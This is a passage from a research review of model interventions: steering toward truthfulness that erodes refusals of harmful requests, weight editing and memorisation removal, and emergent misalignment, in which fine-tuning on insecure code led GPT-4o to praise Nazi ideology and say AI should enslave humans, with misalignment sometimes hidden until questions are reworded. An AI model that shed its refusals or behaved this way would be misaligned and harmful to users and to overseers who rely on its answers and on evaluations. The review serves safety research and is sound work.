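Each β describes how vulnerable a document is to one pattern of damage, and each α describes how strongly a task causes that damage. A single pattern accounted for more than half of the variation, which suggests that some documents are easily forgotten whatever the model learns. Three patterns accounted for at least 69%. Similarity between the new task and the forgotten document explained almost none of the variation, with correlations below 0.1 in magnitude. The model's predictions therefore worsen on multiple documents at once, but Jin and Ren did not connect the patterns to particular components.

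Researchers could apply the same approach to Llama-3.1-8B, where sums, months, weekdays and hours depend on the 28 neurons in layer 18. They could fine-tune 100 or more copies on varied data without arithmetic, then test each copy on matched questions such as "6 + 3" and "three months after June". Month questions that stay within the year are best because the original model answers all of them correctly, whereas errors in wrapping round to January would hide the effect of a faulty sum. The copies may rarely get such easy questions wrong, so the researchers should also record the probability each copy gives to the correct answer.

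The comparison tasks should be about equally difficult but share none of the 28 neurons. They should include calendar questions that require no addition, in case the fine-tuning damages knowledge of the calendar. The researchers would have to confirm by ablation that these tasks don't depend on the neurons. Checking for overlap between whole MLP blocks wouldn't be enough, since Li and Subramani found such overlap even between tasks with little in common. The researchers should also check each wording separately. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for 86 of 136 pairs of task variants, one variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other, but not vice versa.

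Ali's findings suggest three further precautions: giving each answer its own seed, not putting the same worked examples before every question, and using numbers or words rather than letters as answers.

Choosing the tasks in advance also makes weak effects easier to detect. With 100 copies, a single correlation has a typical error of about 0.1, so a true correlation of 0.05 would be invisible. But ten sums and ten month questions give 100 pairs, and if the questions are otherwise independent, the error of their average correlation is only

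0.1 / √100 = 0.01

General damage would also make failures on the tasks occur together, which is why the comparison tasks are needed. Restoring the original weights of the 28 neurons in each damaged copy, as a final step, would distinguish the possible causes more directly.

| Main problem in the copies | Sums and months | Sums and comparison tasks | After restoring the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
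| Fault in the 28 neurons | Fail together | Little correlation | Sums and months both recover |
| General damage | Fail together | Fail together | Little recovery |
| Separate faults | Little correlation | Little correlation | Little recovery |

Restoring 28 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer would show whether any recovery depends on which neurons are restored. Recovery might be incomplete even if the suspected neurons caused the failures, because the rest of the network has also changed.

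Training checkpoints could replace the fine-tuned copies. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a way to find groups of examples on which a model improves at the same point in training. If the model improved on sums and months just as a shared set of neurons began to work, that would support a common cause. But many other abilities improve during training, so this test would need the same comparison tasks.

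Deliberately damaging a model is quicker, but the results are harder to interpret. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal would make a model's speech resemble particular human language disorders. One search method failed in 19 of 42 cases, and in 12 of those the model produced garbled text. Damage that severe would make almost any two tasks fail together. Even precise damage to the 28 neurons would confirm only that sums and months depend on them.

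The fine-tuned copies might show no extra correlation between failures on sums and failures on months. If the neurons still worked in nearly every copy, this would suggest that faults in them are rare. If the neurons were often faulty, the model would probably have other ways to reach the answers.

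## Steering toward truthfulness and the loss of refusals

Deliberately changing a model's internal activity can link two behaviours even if their ordinary failures are unrelated. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that steering made the answers of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful, but at high steering strengths the model also stopped refusing most harmful requests.

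The paper first tests two existing methods for making models more truthful. Inference-time intervention (ITI) strengthens attention heads associated with true answers, and TruthX steers along a direction learned by a separate network. Both made the model more truthful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. With ITI, three Llama 2 models complied with 8–26% of harmful requests, but the paper gives no rates for the unmodified models, so it's unclear how much of this compliance ITI caused.

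### Finding and using the direction

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a single direction that controls truthfulness. They trained the model to give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, such as the belief that you must wait before reporting a missing person. The original weights stayed fixed. Only a small addition to them could change, a rank-1 LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in the part of an MLP block that writes to the residual stream. An addition of this kind can write along only one direction, d, so training has to put whatever makes the answers false into d. Subtracting d should then make answers more truthful:

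new activity = old activity − strength × d

The wrong answers may also differ from the model's usual replies in tone or confidence, so d could represent those differences as well as falsehood.

The table shows results on TruthfulQA questions held out from training and on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject. Harmful compliance is the share of these requests for which another model judged the reply unsafe.

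| Strength toward truthfulness | TruthfulQA score | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (toward false answers) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At strengths 1 and 2, truthfulness hardly changed and refusals mostly remained. Going from 2 to 3 raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.6 points and harmful compliance on AdvBench by 25.7 points. About half of the largest gain in truthfulness came with harmful compliance rates of 28% and 41%. Even at the highest strength, the model still failed on about three quarters of the TruthfulQA questions.

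In these steering experiments, untruthful answers become rarer as failures to refuse harmful requests become more common. The experimenters chose the steering strengths, so this result doesn't show whether the two failures are related in the same way in ordinary use.

Some loss of refusals is intended, because Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness to include not withholding harmless facts. One of their examples is a question about crime statistics that the original model declines to answer. But the requests in AdvBench and StrongReject are harmful, so losing refusals there goes well beyond removing excessive caution.

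### Heads that support both false answers and refusals

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that some attention heads contribute both to false answers and to refusals, so steering that weakens these heads affects both. To find them, they gave the model a right and a wrong answer labelled A and B, and switched off one head at a time. For each answer they calculated

support = log(probability with the head on) − log(probability with the head off)

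A head's score is its support for the wrong answer minus its support for the right one. Suppose that switching off a head lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 60% to 30% and raises that of the right answer from 40% to 70%. Using natural logarithms, the score is

log(0.6 / 0.3) − log(0.4 / 0.7) ≈ 0.69 + 0.56 = 1.25

A positive score means the head favours the false answer. They scored heads for refusals in the same way, with a refusal and a harmful reply as the two options.

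The paper reports a notable overlap between the two groups of attention heads, and steering toward truthfulness weakened both groups. Intervening on the 20 top-ranked shared heads significantly increased harmful compliance, which is good evidence that refusals depend on those heads. But the paper doesn't report how this intervention affected truthfulness, or the effect of intervening on 20 other heads, so the experiment doesn't show that the shared heads cause the trade-off between truthfulness and refusal.

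The overlap itself is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give its size. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads. If half of them had positive scores for false answers and half had positive scores for refusals, chance alone would produce about

1,024 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 256

shared heads. Heads are also coarse units, and Li and Subramani found that a task's own heads and MLP blocks often matter to it little more than those of other tasks.

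Both searches had the model answer A or B, which may have created some of the overlap. A head might simply help the model write the letter of whichever option it already prefers. If the model prefers the false answer to a question and refusal of a request, this head gets a positive score on both, although it contains no information about truth or harm. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also links the format itself to fewer refusals, so heads found this way may differ from those that matter when a model writes a full reply. To find the refusal heads, Mahmoud and colleagues used 157 harmful requests on which steering had already overcome the model's refusals, which also biases the search towards heads that the steering affects.

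### Could strong steering simply damage the model?

Strong steering might also weaken refusals by disrupting the model overall. The rising TruthfulQA score makes a complete breakdown unlikely, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how well the model did on other tasks at the steering strengths where refusals collapsed.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward behaviours such as sycophancy and self-awareness, which changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. They also tested general ability. Accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA mostly changed by less than 5 points, though MMLU accuracy changed by as much as 12.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that general damage doesn't explain the change in compliance. But each of the four Qwen models had exactly the same TriviaQA score in every setting, with or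 without steering, so the steering may not have been active in that test.

Refusals may also be more fragile than other abilities. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to 1–13%, even at strengths that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy by less than 1%. Normal performance on a general test therefore doesn't prove that a direction affects refusals specifically. The much larger increase in Mahmoud and colleagues' study suggests a more specific effect, but the two studies scaled their steering differently.

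A better control would steer the model toward truthfulness while holding the shared heads at their normal output, then repeat this with an equal number of other heads from the same layers. If the shared heads cause the trade-off, holding them steady should restore refusals and remove much of the gain in truthfulness, and holding the others steady should do neither. If refusals return but the gain remains, the two effects depend on different parts of the model. If both sets of heads give similar results, general disruption becomes a more likely cause. Researchers should first locate the heads using full replies rather than letters, and repeat the test in several models, since nearly all the analysis of heads concerns one model.

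Not every change linked to truthfulness weakens refusals. Gao and colleagues found that suppressing H-Neurons, which predict false answers, generally made models less compliant with harmful requests.

### One refusal direction or many

The idea of shared heads is easiest to test if all refusals depend on the same internal signal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises how this view has changed. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction could control refusals. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could do so, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. So a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply.

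In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, unanswerable questions and tasks the model can't do. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees.

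Even so, steering toward refusal along almost any of these directions made three models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The refusals differed in wording. For example, one direction produced replies about the model not being human, and another produced brief statements of confusion. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to the different kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a style or subject. The refusal rates were similar partly because the chosen steering strengths made the models refuse almost every request, which left little room for the directions to differ. But at lower strengths, the directions also showed much the same trade-off between correct and excessive refusals.

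Refusals due to missing knowledge show a similar pattern. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, each of which made most wrong answers begin like refusals.

A steering direction can also affect refusals even if it doesn't directly oppose the refusal direction. Li and colleagues compared steering directions for nine behaviours with each model's main refusal direction. For one type of prompt designed to get round safety training, their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was strongly correlated with the effect on harmful compliance in five of the six models (−0.92 to −0.95), with no clear relationship in the smallest model. But removing the overlapping part from each steering direction typically reduced the effect on compliance by only 15–25%.

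*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives an example of such an indirect effect. A direction for a compliant persona suppressed refusals although its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Removing an overlap of −0.18 would leave

√(1 − 0.18²) ≈ 98%

of the persona direction's length. Later layers can turn what remains into a change in refusals. Steering toward truthfulness could have the same kind of indirect effect, in which case the two behaviours need not share any particular set of heads.

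### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a repair, but they tested it on fine-tuning rather than steering. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too, and they attribute this to the same shared heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads, using a billion tokens of text. They identified features that contribute to refusals and features that contribute to wrong answers, and discarded any that appeared in both groups. The remaining refusal features define a refusal subspace, the set of all directions made by combining them.

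Each step of fine-tuning starts from a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce errors. The repair subtracts the part of the gradient that lies in the refusal subspace. In two dimensions, let the refusal direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the gradient g = (2, 1). The part of g along r is

(2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) × r = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)

Subtracting it leaves

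(2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

This is perpendicular to r, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The model can still learn, but not by moving along r. The larger the share of a task's gradient that lies in the refusal subspace, the less of the gradient remains.

The protection may be less exact in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately. If the projection comes before this rescaling, the first step in the example would be proportional to (1, −1), and

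1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2

so the update would again move slightly along r.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions, once with harmless data and once with harmful examples mixed in. The table compares ordinary LoRA fine-tuning with the repair and with a control that protects randomly chosen features instead.

| Fine-tuning | Commonsense accuracy, harmless data | AdvBench compliance, harmless data | AdvBench compliance, mixed data |
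|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 0.8% | – |
| LoRA | 80.8% | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| LoRA, random features protected | 81.9% | 3.1% | 40.0% |
| LoRA, refusal features protected | 82.7% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data left little damage to repair, but the repair helped a lot with mixed data. The random control shows that this benefit depended mostly on which features were protected. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results. The repair also slightly raised TruthfulQA scores in both models, while ordinary LoRA fine-tuning lowered them.

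The main drawbacks are the need to train the autoencoder and a small loss of accuracy on other tasks. Average accuracy over seven tasks was lower than with ordinary LoRA on harmless data, at 75.1% versus 76.4% in Llama and 74.0% versus 76.1% in Qwen. The paper also reports a gain of about 19 points over fine-tuning without LoRA, but this is based on an arithmetic error. The seven scores it lists for that method average 68.7%, not 56.15%, so the gain is about 6 points.

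These results show that protecting refusal features helps preserve refusals. They don't confirm that false answers and refusals share heads, since the repair could work equally well if fine-tuning damaged refusals for some other reason. They also don't show that the repair would prevent the loss of refusals caused by steering toward truthfulness.

### Removing the side effect from a steering direction

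Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, applied a similar projection to steering itself. They used training to find the direction to remove, rather than removing a known refusal direction. The training rewarded refusals of harmful requests, while requiring that the steering keep its intended effect and that the model not refuse more harmless requests. They tested steering toward self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table gives average compliance with harmful requests across these behaviours and seven types of prompt.

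| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original direction | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The intended effects averaged 88% of their original size in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. In Llama, false refusals of borderline requests rose by up to about 4 points. Both limits were necessary, because without them false refusals of harmless requests rose by about 50 points in one test.

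Removing more directions did not help much. In a test of power-seeking in Qwen2.5-7B, removing one direction kept the whole intended effect. Removing two reduced harmful compliance slightly further but lost more than half of that effect, and removing four or eight reduced harmful compliance no more than removing one. A single direction can be enough to correct a particular side effect, even if refusals in general involve many.

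In both Qwen models, compliance fell below its level without steering, so the method must do more than cancel the side effect. What remains of the steering direction encourages refusals. Li and Kasneci did not test steering toward truthfulness, but their results suggest that two behaviours don't have to trade off just because one steering direction affects both.

### Other side effects

Side effects are easy to miss if researchers test only ordinary prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) say steering should preserve three things: general abilities, closely related behaviour, and that same related behaviour under harder conditions. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models mostly kept their general abilities and their refusals of plainly harmful requests. But when the harmful requests came with text designed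 to get round safety training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety score fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the steering method.

Part of the reason may be that such text makes the model's internal activity for harmful requests resemble its activity for harmless ones, so steering that encourages answers to harmless requests affects harmful ones too. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a similar shift caused by steering for harmless purposes, which also makes replies less likely to begin with a refusal.

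Goyal and Daumé III found the same weakness when they steered models to rely on a supplied document instead of their own knowledge. The models followed relevant documents more faithfully and could still answer from memory without one, but they were more likely to give wrong answers when the text was irrelevant or misleading. Steering can therefore reduce one kind of false answer while increasing another.

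Broader tests suggest that such effects are common. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares five steering methods in three models, using 18 datasets that cover refusals, bias, fabrication and other behaviours. Every method substantially affected behaviours it was not meant to change. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examines steering against social stereotypes. In models without fine-tuning, steering suppressed stereotyped answers as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. Researchers could not detect this difference from a lower overall rate of stereotyped answers, so they also need to check which answers changed.

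## Side effects of editing weights and of narrow fine-tuning

A change to a model's weights applies to every later prompt, including prompts that nobody tested, whereas steering lasts only while a researcher is altering the model's activity. Researchers change weights to correct a fact, delete memorised text or teach a model a narrow task, and each kind of change can alter behaviour well beyond its target.

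### Writing a fact into an MLP matrix

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), a well-known method for correcting a single fact. It treats a matrix in an MLP block as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the pattern of neuron activity that a subject such as "Rome" produces. The value is what the matrix then writes to the residual stream, such as the information that Rome is in Italy. To make the model place Rome in France instead, the edit keeps the key and changes the value.

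Let W be the matrix, k the key for Rome and v the new value. The simplest edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk) × kᵀ / (k · k)

The added matrix has rank one, so it writes only along the difference between the new value and the old one. How much it writes depends on the input. For any other key x,

change in output = (v − Wk) × (k · x) / (k · k)

So the edit changes the output for every key that overlaps k, and only keys at right angles to k escape.

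Two-number vectors are enough to see this. Let the output (1, 0) mean Italy and (0, 1) mean France. Suppose that the key for Rome is (1, 0), the key for Milan is (0.6, 0.8), and both give Italy before the edit. The edit adds (−1, 1) to Rome's output, which becomes France. Milan's key overlaps Rome's by 0.6, so Milan's output becomes

(1, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.4, 0.6)

The matrix now leans towards placing Milan in France, although nobody edited Milan.

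A more careful edit can leave Milan unchanged. A researcher may use any vector u for which u · k = 1 in place of kᵀ / (k · k). The vector (1, −0.75) qualifies, and its product with Milan's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the model still places Milan in Italy. But this edit changes the output for a third city with the key (0, 1) by −0.75 times the difference, whereas the simple edit left it alone. In two dimensions, no choice of u protects both cities. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but a model also stores many facts. ROME chooses u from the statistics of keys in ordinary text, which keeps the average disturbance small but doesn't protect any particular fact.

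### Neighbouring facts and general ability

Editing one fact should sometimes change others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) points out that if an edit moves Rome to France, the Colosseum should move too. Similarly, changing Lionel Messi's team may mean changing his league and country of residence. But the overlap between keys need not match these logical connections. Rome's key may resemble Milan's because both are Italian cities, yet hardly overlap with the Colosseum's. Editing Rome's location would then wrongly change Milan's as well and leave the Colosseum in Italy.

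The errors researchers find therefore depend on which facts they check. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) compares two ways of choosing those facts. One follows links from the edited fact through a database of related facts, which would lead to the Colosseum. The other groups facts by similarity of meaning, which seems more likely to catch an error about Milan.

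The usual test for unwanted changes, called locality, checks whether the edited model gives the same answers to unrelated questions as before. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found this test too lenient, because it covers only the model's responses to given prompts, and proposed comparing all the probabilities the model assigns. If Milan's output had moved only to (0.6, 0.4), the model would still answer Italy, and the usual test would miss the change.

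Editing can also harm performance on tasks unrelated to the edited facts, especially after many edits in a row. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that MEND, a method in which a second network computes the edit, significantly harmed LLaMA-2 7B's general abilities after just 20 edits. The same number of edits generally did more damage to larger models.

The study attributes the decline to the matrix's condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix can stretch an input. This ratio grows as edits accumulate, and each new edit disturbs the output more. The study's proposed method, PRUNE, limits that growth. With PRUNE added to MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, LLaMA-2 7B stayed close to its original performance after 100 edits.

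The evidence for a shared component differs between the two kinds of damage. Editing one fact always changes the edited matrix's output for similar facts somewhat, because their keys overlap, though later layers may amplify or cancel the change. The loss of general ability could also come from sharing, since Li and Subramani found that unrelated tasks depend on the same MLP blocks. But it could equally come from a matrix so distorted that it handles all inputs badly. PRUNE's success slightly favours the distortion explanation, because the method works without any information about which tasks use the matrix.

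Li and Subramani note that Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact in a model by causal tests does not straightforwardly show where to edit it. One likely reason is that the residual stream is additive. An edit in one layer can outweigh what another layer has added, so it may succeed in a place that never held the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited component was responsible for the original answer.

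### Removing memorised text

Deleting memorised passages is harder than correcting a fact, because nobody has a full list of what a model has memorised. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without such a list. It uses loss curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises as its weights move in a given direction.

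For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high along the directions that store it. But each passage has its own directions, so averaging over many texts reverses the pattern. Suppose that one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and that another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised text and 0 for the rest. The averages are

shared direction: (1,000 × 1) / 1,000 = 1

memorised direction: (1 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.1

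Directions with low average curvature are therefore the better candidates for deletion.

Exact curvature is too expensive to calculate for a language model. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which divides each weight matrix into components that link one input pattern to one output pattern:

average curvature ≈ strength of the input pattern × sensitivity of the error to the output pattern

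They estimated both factors from about 20 million tokens of text. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which has to train on examples of the text to forget, reduced it to 60.0%.

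The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but then answered 220 instead of 260. Factual accuracy fell most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to its original level, while accuracy on the most common kinds of facts changed by only a few points.

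General damage explains part of the loss in arithmetic. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84. But general damage alone would not affect arithmetic in particular. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, the model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score went from 26.1% to 26.3%.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialised directions that other tasks rarely use. As evidence, they show that performance fell most on tasks whose activity ran most strongly along the deleted components. They acknowledge that a model of this size may simply have memorised many sums.

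The edit may instead have damaged a shared adder like the one in Llama-3.1-8B. Low average curvature means that ordinary text rarely depends on a component. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so even a component that every sum depends on could have low average curvature. Testing the edited model on questions about months and hours would help to decide between the two explanations. If the edit removed memorised sums, accuracy should fall less on these questions than on sums. If it damaged a shared adder, accuracy should also fall on the questions that need the same additions.

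### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Fine-tuning has the widest side effects, even though the training data may cover only one narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no answer mentioned it. On new coding tasks, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideology. The more capable GPT-4.1 gave such answers about half the time.

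This is called emergent misalignment, and its measured rate depends heavily on the questions asked. The first report of the GPT-4o result gave a rate of 20% on eight chosen questions but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself cause it. Training a model to accept harmful requests did not produce it either, and the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the loss of refusals that steering can cause. In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so Betley and colleagues proposed that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code.

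The paper also reports the effect in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the link between insecure code and harmful advice can exist before assistant training. One of its hypotheses is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so teaching a model one kind strengthens the others.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such features in GPT-4o. They compared the activity of 2.1 million learned features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and steered the model with each. Of the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, the strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned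 answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers.

On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice rewards any change that makes such answers more likely, including strengthening a malicious or reckless character. The model's other answers change too, because that character's behaviour isn't confined to code.

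In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found comparable features in four open models. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. Fine-tuning strengthens some features and weakens others. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of the weakened features realigns the model.

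Steering alone doesn't show that fine-tuning has to work through these features. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this by removing the suspected part during training. Nadaf first gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses to read twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The directions found for four unrelated domains, including medicine and code, overlapped by 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

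Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing these directions, the persona subspace, from its activity at every step:

| Change | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace with as many dimensions removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |

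Of the experiments on lasting changes to weights, this one comes closest to showing that a shared component causes the spread, because the subspace existed before the fine-tuning and removing it had an effect that removing a random subspace did not.

But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give. Its score for that behaviour dropped from 0.90 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps it never learned the narrow behaviour and so had nothing to generalize. Nadaf adds that this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that improved all answers would automatically lower it. The random subspace may also have carried far less of the model's activity than the persona subspace, which would make it a weak comparison. All the results come from one model.

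Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Removing it from the weight updates during training, instead of from the activity, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Mahmoud and colleagues protected refusals with the same kind of operation on weight updates, so a repair that works for one behaviour may fail for another.

### A broader lesson or general damage

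Bad behaviour might also spread to unrelated tasks because the model infers something broad from narrow data. Nadaf calls this the inference account, in which competent but harmful answers are evidence about what kind of speaker gives them, and the model adjusts its representation of the speaker in every context. In the accumulation account, training happens to change directions that also govern unrelated behaviour, without any such inference.

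The control with insecure code for teaching supports the inference account, but less strongly than it first appeared to. In Nadaf's own runs, models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for plain insecure code. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no innocent explanation, but the difference was only about 7% of the push shared by the two datasets.

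The inference account is compatible with a shared component. If a model infers that it is playing a reckless speaker, it has to represent that conclusion somewhere, and persona features are the obvious candidates. General damage is a more serious alternative to the shared-component explanation, because fine-tuning that disrupts a model may cause odd answers of every kind.

*Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports the results of fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. Among coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) counted as misaligned, close to the 4.0% that another study found after training on misaligned code. Almost any unusual fine-tuning may therefore produce low rates of misalignment, but high rates are harder to explain this way. When Nadaf spread the same amount of data over four domains, harmful data led to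 misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and harmless data 1.0%.

Fine-tuning could also do more specific damage. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts a model towards darker characters and also damages its ability to represent different characters. If so, the persona features would both cause the misalignment and be damaged by the fine-tuning.

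### One effect or several

The largest comparison so far suggests that emergent misalignment varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, fabrication and abusive language. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data and expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

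shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 77% after it, the shift is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43.

The average shift across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely shifted, so the prompts alone can't explain the effect. General damage may contribute to Ministral's shift, since the model also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. Qwen3.8's shift may be small because the training method left unchanged most of the components that move information between positions.

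Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original example, gave an average score of 0.00 on the original eight questions across these models. But it shifted discrimination by 0.18, which those questions don't detect. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the figures for individual combinations are uncertain.

Many of these behaviours also worsened together across the 104 fine-tuned copies. A copy's score on the original eight questions accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans, 77% in fabrication and 76% in abusive content, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. However, some of the eight models are far more susceptible than others, and that alone could explain why the behaviours are correlated. Comparing the 13 copies of a single model with one another would remove the effect of these differences.

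A single persona feature can't explain all of the behaviour. Among pairs of copies with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern inside GPT-4o, where the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also describes distinct personas in Qwen 2.5 32B after fine-tuning on different domains.

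### Repairs that leave the problem in place

Emergent misalignment can appear easy to undo. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it for 35 steps on secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, so the repair also generalized across domains. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such results. Its models seemed to recover almost at once, but largely because the aligned and misaligned examples differed in length.

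A more troubling possibility is that the misalignment remains but ordinary questions no longer reveal it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated several repairs and then reworded the test questions to resemble the training data:

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
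| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

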